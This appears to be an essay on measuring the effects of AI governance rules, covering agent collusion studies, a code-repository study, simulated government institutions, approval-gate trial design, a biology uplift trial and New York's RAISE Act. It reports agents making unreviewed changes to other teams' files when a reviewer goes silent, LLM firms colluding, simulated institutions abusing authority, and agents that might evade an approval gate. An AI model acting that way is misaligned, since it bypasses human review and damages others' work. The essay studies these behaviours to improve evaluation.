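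Each regime had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the ungoverned runs (50%) and 5 of the institutional ones (5.6%). The average score on a graded scale of collusion was 3.1 in the ungoverned runs and 1.8 in the institutional ones. The written ban, which tested whether telling the firms not to collude would be enough, brought no reliable improvement.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues take the result to illustrate that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure". A test of one ban is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Wording can matter a great deal. In GovSim, prompts with an explicit limit worked better than abstract ones. Failing to find a reliable improvement also does not establish that the ban had no effect.

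Under the institutional regime, the firms faced penalties and could also see the published rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the change in behaviour to both the incentives and this public information. A fourth arm with the same published rules but no enforcement would separate their effects.

The study measures collusion mainly through market structure, such as how far each firm specialises, and the penalties also respond to market results. Firms penalised for specialising could stop doing so and still hold back output to keep prices high. The prices buyers pay would therefore be a more convincing test of whether the rule protects them.

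### A score that contains the rule

This problem is much worse in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026). The study simulates 80 agents in a network where a few have many connections. Every ten steps, a program chooses a persuasion campaign to make the agents cooperate more. Without constraints, it picks the campaign with the largest expected effect. A simple filter rejects campaigns that use fear, make misleading or exaggerated claims, or exceed an intensity limit. The full governance layer adds a preference for milder campaigns, cuts the dose by 30% and makes the effects fade faster.

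The researchers score each regime by multiplying four quantities, each between 0 and 1.

| | Full governance | Filter only | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| Composite score | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |

Full governance produces the least cooperation and the highest composite score. Much of its lead comes from the definition of autonomy:

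autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × q,

where q is the average, over all agents, of each agent's exposure to the campaigns multiplied by its susceptibility. The governance layer cuts exposure directly, so the autonomy score has to rise.

The 80 agents also run on a formula rather than a language model. The formula gives each agent a probability of cooperating, which rises with the same exposure. More exposure therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy, and the experiment largely works out what the two equations already imply. It cannot show whether real people, or real AI agents, would keep more control over their decisions.

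The ranking depends on the choice of 0.18 as the constant. Leaving autonomy out of the product gives 0.752 for full governance, 0.743 for the unconstrained regime and 0.764 for the filter alone. Halving the constant puts the filter ahead of full governance, by 0.749 to 0.747. De Curtò and de Zarzà tested the score's sensitivity to four other parameters, such as the agents' average susceptibility, but not to this one.

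They defend the multiplication by arguing that no amount of cooperation should make up for a collapse in autonomy. This is a reasonable moral position, and multiplying does give a low score to a regime that does very badly on one component. But the argument doesn't justify the choice of 0.18, which sets how much a given amount of exposure lowers autonomy.

The unconstrained program chose a fear campaign every time, but the researchers had added the rule-breaking campaigns to the pool. The language model itself consistently proposed factual moral appeals. Adding bad candidates is a fair way to test a filter, but the result is not evidence that an ungoverned language model would try to manipulate anyone.

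A team that wants a composite score should fix its components and weights before the runs, report every component, and check whether removing any one of them changes the ranking. At least one component should measure something the governance rule does not control. In a study of persuasion with human participants, this component could test whether they held false beliefs afterwards.

### Less rule-breaking, but how much less harm?

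A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about. Relying on one can be dangerous. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Rule-breaking by agents is also a surrogate, because the rule exists to prevent some harm and breaches are usually easier to count than the harm.

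*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies two agents working on separate tasks in one code repository. Each agent can edit only its own files and must ask a reviewer for changes to the other's. After two tasks, the reviewer stops responding. The agent that owns a file then often makes the change for the other agent, although nobody told it to help and it gains nothing by doing so. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. The owner stays within its permissions, but the change skips review.

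Half the tasks are traps, in which the obvious way to do a favour breaks an absent team's software, though a safe way always exists. A favour counts as harmful if the absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again.

The researchers tested several prompt rules on one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 200 tasks for each rule. One rule told agents who wanted a change to another agent's file to send the request only to the reviewer. The agents complied fully, and direct requests to the file's owner fell from 42.5% of tasks to zero. But owners could still see the requests to the reviewer in a shared channel, and they often made the changes without being asked directly. The share of tasks in which owners made these changes fell only from 86% to 61%. Of the changes owners made on trap tasks, 44.7% were harmful before the rule and 44.4% after it.

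Each favour was as dangerous as before, and harm fell only because agents did fewer favours. Assuming favours were as common on trap tasks as on other tasks, harmful favours fell from about 38 to about 27 per 100 trap tasks. A team that counted only direct requests would have reported complete success, and a team that measured only harm per favour would have reported no effect. Harm per task is the better measure because it reflects both how often agents do favours and how dangerous those favours are.

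Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm, using only trap tasks. In one arm, agents lost points whenever they broke an absent team's tests. In two others, agents received a report after each task. One version of the report listed the failures and the files responsible, and the other also identified the exact edit that caused them. The table gives figures per 100 tasks.

| | Favours | Harmful favours | Requesters' tasks passed |
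|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5 | 34.0 | 77.5 |
| Penalty | 70.5 | 17.0 | 70.5 |
| Report of failures and files | 82.5 | 21.0 | 83.0 |
| Report naming the exact edit | 87.0 | 18.0 | 83.5 |

The most detailed report roughly halved the harm, but favours became more common, so someone who counted only changes that skipped review would have concluded that the report made the agents worse. The report prevented about as much harm as the penalty did, and requesters finished more of their work.

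How often favours are harmful also varies between models. In the main experiment, at most 1.4% of the favours that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on trap tasks were harmful, compared with 25% to 75% for the three other models. Banning favours would therefore stop Claude from giving a lot of help while preventing very little harm.

### An improvement with no number

Some claims about governance rules are not backed by a measured effect. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) tested what he calls governance scaffolds on three small models. These are prompts that impose a format or require the model to check its work, so they are much narrower than what "scaffold" usually means.

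Without these prompts, the three models' accuracy was 25%, 50% and 50%. With them, the results table lists the first model as "Improved (qualitative)" and the other two as "No change". Ruddell explains that the automated tests did not record the first model's new accuracy. The paper therefore gives no size for the only benefit it reports, and a second team could not tell whether it had replicated it. Ruddell also writes in the abstract that the prompts made a third model worse, but no model in the results got worse.

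The baseline figures are consistent with three and six passes on 12 types of task. If accuracy with the prompts was measured on the same scale, one extra pass would have raised it by about eight points, so a result of "no change" may miss an effect of several points. The one model that improved also had the lowest baseline, and low scores that are partly bad luck tend to rise on a second test even without treatment.

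Ruddell does give numbers for his main question, whether a model's internal activity gives a warning before it settles on a wrong answer. In the model Phi-3, on one arithmetic problem with deterministic output, the warning came 57 tokens ahead, early enough to allow a monitor-triggered intervention. When he ran the problem 50 times at temperature 0.7, the warning appeared in only 17 runs, so a company that bought a monitor because of the first result would usually get no warning. Ruddell discloses that his company sells assessments based on this method. He provides the detailed formula only on request, which makes the method harder for others to check.

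### Severe failures and the rule of three

A rule can prevent many small failures without affecting the worst ones. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru measured both kinds in simulations where language models play government institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. The institutions follow one of three templates, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differ in how they distribute and oversee authority. The templates do not represent real countries. A judge model scored 28,112 transcript segments. A run counts as a failure if any segment contains rule-breaking above a threshold, and as severe if any segment contains serious abuse of authority or corrupt exchange.

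The table gives the percentage of runs for four of the six models.

| Model | Outcome | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Any failure | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| | Severe | 50 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Any failure | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| | Severe | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Any failure | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| | Severe | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Any failure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
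| | Severe | 80 | 50 | 100 |

The overall failure rate is a poor guide to the severe failure rate. GPT-5-mini failed in most runs under both the communist and the federal template, but severe failures were three times as common under the communist one. Qwen3.5-9B failed in every run under every template, but its severe failure rate ranged from 50% to 100% across templates. A company that cares most about severe failures has to define and count them separately in its plan.

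Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru argue that governance structure matters more than the choice of model, at least among models that don't fail all the time. This is true of GPT-5-mini and Claude. But across all the models except Qwen3.5-4B, which had severe failures in every run, the average rate of severe failures varies more between models (17% to 77%) than between governance templates (34% to 55%). The templates also differ in several ways at once, so the lower rates under the socialist template don't show which feature helped.

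The count of 28,112 segments makes the study sound larger than it is, because segments of the same run are not independent. The researchers rightly report results by run. Most of the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs for each combination of model and template. Claude's 0% rate of severe failures under the socialist template would then mean no severe failures in about ten runs.

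The rule of three is a quick way to interpret such zeros. If each trial has a probability p of a severe failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still reasonably be as high as about 3/n. A team that sees no failures in 300 trials can't rule out a rate of 1%. For ten trials, this rule gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%, so Claude could still have a severe failure in a quarter of such runs. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

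Comparing two arms is even harder, because detecting a fall in severe failures from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 episodes per arm. Researchers can use fewer episodes if they write tasks that provoke severe failures, much like the traps Choudhury and colleagues used. Failures then become common enough to compare the arms, but the rates no longer estimate how often severe failures would happen in ordinary use.

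### Lost work and agents that adapt

Choudhury and colleagues' strictest prompt rule told agents not to make any change that their own task did not need. The agents always obeyed it, unlike the written ban on collusion, perhaps because they had nothing to gain by breaking it. This ended the favours and the harm they caused, but the requesters' pass rate fell from 86% to zero because they could not finish without the other agent's files.

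Measuring harm alone would miss that drawback. A governance study should also compare the rule with other ways of solving the problem. In a smaller experiment, Choudhury and colleagues kept the reviewer available throughout. Favours disappeared, and the requesters passed 93% of their tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer went silent. The strict rule looks like a poor choice compared with keeping a reviewer available.

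Rules can also lose their effect as agents get used to them. When Choudhury and colleagues banned direct requests, the owner had volunteered every remaining favour. The agents also remembered earlier tasks, and their behaviour changed over time. In the trap-only experiment without any intervention, favours occurred in 50% of the sequences on the first task after the reviewer went silent and in about 85% later. A test that gave each agent a single task would have missed much of the problem.

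Agents can also adapt in useful ways. When they received reports on the damage they had done, they kept doing favours but chose safer edits. To detect either kind of change, researchers need to give agents memory across a sequence of tasks and compare the early tasks with the late ones. They should also keep at least one measure of harm out of the agents' feedback, so that the agents cannot learn to score well on it without avoiding the harm.

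Developers may also adapt to an approval gate by rewriting the agent's prompts until the agent stops triggering approvals. The new prompts could make the agent more careful, or merely lead it to use commands that the gate doesn't detect.

### Four arms for the approval gate

The registered plan for the approval gate tests the gate and its notice together. Two more arms would separate the effects of the notice, the pause and the reviewer's judgement.

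| Arm | What happens when the agent issues a risky command |
|---|---|
| No gate | The command runs at once. |
| Notice only | The prompt says that risky commands need approval, but the command runs at once. |
| Sham gate | The agent sees the notice. The command waits about as long as a review would take, and then runs. |
| Real gate | The agent sees the notice. The command waits until a reviewer approves or refuses it. |

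The sham gate works like a placebo and is safe as long as the episodes run on disposable copies of the server. If the real gate does no better than the sham one, the company is paying reviewers who add nothing beyond a delay. If the team can run only three arms, it should drop the sham gate and keep the notice, which is the cheapest alternative and the one a sceptic would suggest first.

The plan's primary outcome includes violations that a reviewer approved, so the gate cannot bring the count close to zero merely by definition. But the outcome is still partly a surrogate for harm, because deleting a backed-up file may hurt nobody. For each violation, someone who does not know which arm it came from should record what the company would have lost and how long the repair would take.

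The team should also define a severe failure before the runs, such as unrecoverable data loss or customer records leaving the company. If 880 episodes with the gate produce none, the true rate could still be about 1 in 290. At a thousand tasks a week, that would be three or four such failures each week.

Some episodes should have no reviewer available, so that the team can see what the agent does when its approval request times out. It might stop, find a command that the approval gate does not cover, or ask another agent with access to the same server for help. The team also has to count violations by that second agent.

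Finally, the team has to weigh violations against finished tasks. If the gate cuts violations from 12 to 8 per 100 episodes but finished tasks fall from 80 to 60, the company avoids four violations but finishes twenty fewer tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how bad those four violations would have been.

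## Evidence for oversight procedures and laws

When an intervention acts on people or companies, researchers have fewer independent units to compare and can seldom assign them at random. The approval-gate team can run its agent hundreds of times on fresh copies of a server, but an engineer who has already seen a task can't come to it fresh again, and a state legislature passes a law only once. Other conditions also change during the study period, and the data often come from the regulated companies.

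### Trials that randomise people

Suppose the company wants to know whether violations fall when a second engineer reviews each change an agent proposes. It could send a random half of the changes to review. But an engineer who expects some reviews may take more care over every change, which would shrink the difference between the arms. Randomising whole teams avoids most of this problem but requires far more data, because changes from the same team tend to resemble each other. If each team contributes m changes, and a share ρ of the variation lies between teams, the required sample grows by a factor of

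1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 changes per team and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Detecting a fall in violations from 12% to 8% took about 880 independent episodes per arm, so here it would take about 3,040 changes, or 61 teams per arm. Watching each team for longer helps only a little, because one team's changes can't provide more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent changes. The company would still need at least 44 teams per arm, so a convincing trial would probably have to involve several companies.

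*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. Most of them would also suit a trial of an oversight rule. They include the familiar advice to register the protocol, name one primary outcome and hide from graders which arm a result came from. They also advise researchers to give the two arms interfaces that differ only in the feature being tested, and to disclose any support from companies whose products are being tested.

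Several guidelines deal with participants who don't do what their arm requires, such as someone in the control arm who opens a chatbot on a phone. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to track actual use but keep everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them.

The most demanding guideline sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. At 80% power, this raises the required sample by about 70%, from 880 to 1,490 per arm in the approval-gate example. The stricter threshold suits claims that a safeguard works, but it is less suitable for trials meant to detect a danger, because at a given sample size it makes a real danger easier to miss.

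Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle with the cost of following the guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether doing so improves research.

### The biology trial

The best-known trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials. The registered primary endpoint was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing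 a harmless virus.

Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided test gave p = 0.759, so there was no evidence that access helped.

The trial provides evidence against a large absolute rise in success but leaves the relative effect uncertain. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to the models, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −10 to +7. That is hard to reconcile with the 21.6-point rise Hong and colleagues had planned for, from 18.8% to 40.4%, or with the 15-point rise predicted by the experts and forecasters they surveyed. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access might have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling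 of the odds.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that people with access would succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that access helps at all.

The Bayesian model also gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The two differ because the model borrows information from individual tasks, and people with access did better on four of the five. Borrowing is reasonable when successes are rare, but it assumes that the effect of access on one task helps predict its effect on another. Estimates can also depend on the choice of analysis. Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in which 74% of reanalyses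 agreed with the original study's conclusion but only 34% came close to its estimate. The other models that Hong and colleagues tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring.

The registered analysis therefore supports the claim that access produced no detectable rise in completion of the core tasks. The later analysis supports a hypothesis for the next trial, that access helps modestly with individual tasks. Citing only the first result as proof of safety would overstate it, as would citing the later estimate of 1.4 as an established effect.

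The cell-growing task shows how a secondary result can look stronger than it is. The success rate was 68.8% with access and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But attendance could depend on how well the work was going, and the trial tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require p < 0.0125, which neither result meets.

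Hong and colleagues report two entries on AsPredicted. They filed the protocol (#235922) before participants started, and the statistical analysis plan (#249463) during the study, before the analysts learned who was in which arm. They disclose two changes that affect the primary endpoint:

- The protocol specified a z-test, which is unreliable when successes are this rare, so the later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test. This made no difference to the conclusion, since the z-test gives p ≈ 0.64.
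- They cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original level. They did this after the laboratory work ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the old level.

The second change could have altered the headline counts. Nobody analysing the data knew at that point which arm was which, so they could not have picked a level to favour one. Reporting results under both the old and new rules, as Kelly and colleagues recommend, would still be useful here.

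The trial's randomisation method is worth copying. An independent statistician assigned the arms using public random numbers that a US government institute issued at times registered in advance, so nobody could rerun the draw until it produced a convenient split.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmark tests can be trusted. He notes that this works only if companies can tighten safeguards after a release. It would not work for models that people have already downloaded, because companies cannot recall them.

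Gains in laboratory performance also don't directly measure increases in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The trial tested access to models, so it is evidence about the size of a risk, not about whether a law would reduce it.

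### Comparing places and dates

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

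The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares New York's law with similar ones in California and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, due to begin in 2028.

An evaluation of these laws that compared New York with a state that has none would probably fail, because a developer offers much the same model everywhere and is unlikely to run one safety programme for New York and another for Texas. If the law made models safer, Texans would benefit too, and the comparison would show no effect.

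Researchers could compare companies instead. Suppose outside testers find that dangerous failures fall from 40 to 25 per 1,000 tests at large developers after the law takes effect, and from 45 to 35 at smaller ones. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(25 − 40) − (35 − 45) = −5.

Failures at the large developers fell by 15, but failures at the smaller ones fell by 10 anyway, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of only 5. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law.

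That assumption is doubtful for companies of very different sizes. New York also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the extra duties on large developers. The main extra duty is publishing a safety framework, which California already requires. An estimate near zero might mean only that New York's requirement added little to California's.

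There are also very few companies. Suppose there are eight frontier developers, five of them large. There are 56 ways to choose five companies from eight. Even if lawmakers had chosen the five by lottery, a test that reshuffles the companies could not give a p-value below 1/56, or about 0.018, so no result could meet the 0.005 threshold.

Finally, New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the same time, and federal policy is changing too. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Companies that expect a court to strike down a law may put little effort into complying with it.

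Pre-registration can't remove these problems, but it can stop researchers from picking the comparison that gives the answer they want. The effective dates are public, so researchers can register a plan before any of the later data exist. Two possible plans follow.

| | New York's reporting deadline | Illinois's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Register before | 1 January 2027 | The first audit |
| Question | Do developers report incidents sooner than under California's 15-day rule? | Do developers follow their own safety frameworks more closely? |
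| Primary outcome | Days from the first trace of an incident in the company's logs to its report | Share of promised safeguards that an outside examiner finds working |
| Comparison | The same companies' reports to California in 2026 | The same companies, examined every quarter in 2027 and 2028 |
| Main rival explanation | Illinois's law starts on the same day. | Companies may be improving anyway, or may prepare before the audits begin. |

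Both plans need data that the states or companies would have to release. The Illinois plan would be much stronger if the audits were done in random order, because companies still waiting for an audit could then serve as controls for those already audited.

### More reports, fewer incidents

The number of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of whether a reporting law works, because it also depends on the share of incidents that companies report. Suppose real incidents fall from 100 to 80 in the law's first year, while the share that companies report rises from 20% to 60%. The official count then rises from 20 to 48. If companies instead come to fear that reports will lead to lawsuits, the count can fall while incidents become more common.

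A second, independent source of reports can help separate the two effects. New York's law lets anyone report a suspected incident to the state, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Researchers could use the overlap between companies' and outsiders' reports to estimate the total number of incidents, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

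| Invented figures | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by companies | 20 | 48 |
| Reported by outsiders | 25 | 20 |
| Reported by both | 5 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 20 × 25 / 5 = 100 | 48 × 20 / 12 = 80 |

The estimate recovers the true fall because outsiders noticed a quarter of all incidents in both years, whether or not the company reported them. In practice, the most visible incidents are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is also very sensitive to small numbers. If the overlap before the law had been 3 instead of 5, it would have been 167. New York will have no official list of outsiders' reports for 2026, so researchers would have to build one from press coverage and security disclosures, using inclusion rules they had registered beforehand.

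Companies also have some control over what enters the record. According to Infobae, the 72-hour deadline applies once a company determines that a serious incident has occurred or has reasonable grounds to believe that one has. A company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its decision when the evidence is clear, but in doubtful cases it is the first to judge whether its grounds are reasonable. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company that assesses its risks less thoroughly will have less to report.

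Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe an incentive for companies not to look for problems. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can end up as evidence in court. They also point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Their remedy is to require documentation and open it to outside scrutiny. That is plausible, though a duty to hand over documents could make engineers more reluctant to write things down unless the law specifies what they must record.

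Full compliance with a law would not prove that the law had reduced harm. A company can register, publish a framework and report every incident on time while its models cause as much damage as before. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. By the rule of three, three years without such an incident would be compatible with a rate as high as about one a year. Evaluators will have to rely on surrogate outcomes for a long time, so it matters that some of these outcomes come from outside the companies.

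A new centre at Binghamton University in New York will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers. If it gave each developer's models comparable, unpublished tests every quarter, its results would not depend on what the companies chose to report.

### How much evidence a law needs beforehand

Good evidence about a law usually comes after it passes, so some people would rather wait to legislate. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". They called for research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, and for a plan linking possible future conditions to policy responses. The argument for waiting is that a law based on a false alarm burdens people without benefit and may be hard to repeal.

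Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. They also accuse industries of using demands for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. Casper and colleagues say that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not list. A general note that some authors had other affiliations was later added to the article. Readers should know about such interests, but the interests don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

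More usefully, the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, such as deploying a certain model, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register models. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

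Casper and colleagues themselves say that the 2024 article also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, though without specifying what regulators should do about them. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to make such measures compulsory now.

On measures that impose little burden, Casper and colleagues have the better argument. A company can't reasonably cite a lack of evidence about incidents as a reason not to report them. But their historical examples (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) are all cases where the danger turned out to be real, and a fair record would also include false alarms. They also call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible", but process rules can be burdensome when they require outside assessments or take safety staff away from other work.

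Policymakers who wait for evidence also have to consider who supplies it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US regulators, describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by providing large amounts of complex information. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams think a noisy research literature makes capture easier, and want policymakers to demand pre-registration and the publication of negative results. Those demands would improve the evidence on both sides, but policymakers would still have to decide whether to act before it arrives.

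Much of this dispute runs together two questions, whether a measure is justified under uncertainty and whether anyone has shown that it works. Suppose a disaster costing L has a probability p each year, a law would prevent a share e of such disasters, and complying with it costs c a year. Ignoring other benefits and costs, the law is worth having if

p × L × e > c.

If a $1 billion disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year and compliance costs $10 million a year, the law has to prevent at least 20% of such disasters to justify its cost. Two legislators could agree that no study has measured e, the share of disasters the law would prevent, and still vote differently because one guesses 40% and the other 5%. Neither guess is evidence that the law works, but a legislator can vote for it without claiming to have such evidence.

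The same reasoning applies to safeguards inside companies. The organiser of the biology trial wants developers to build them before any trial shows an urgent need, because they take months to develop and they improve with use. He also suggests deciding beforehand which results would require a company to switch them on.

Legislators could likewise pass a law without knowing whether it will work and set a date to check. New York's new oversight office will publish annual reports, according to the governor's signing statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. If the office registered its measures of success before the law takes effect, readers of the first report would know that it had not chosen them because they happened to improve.
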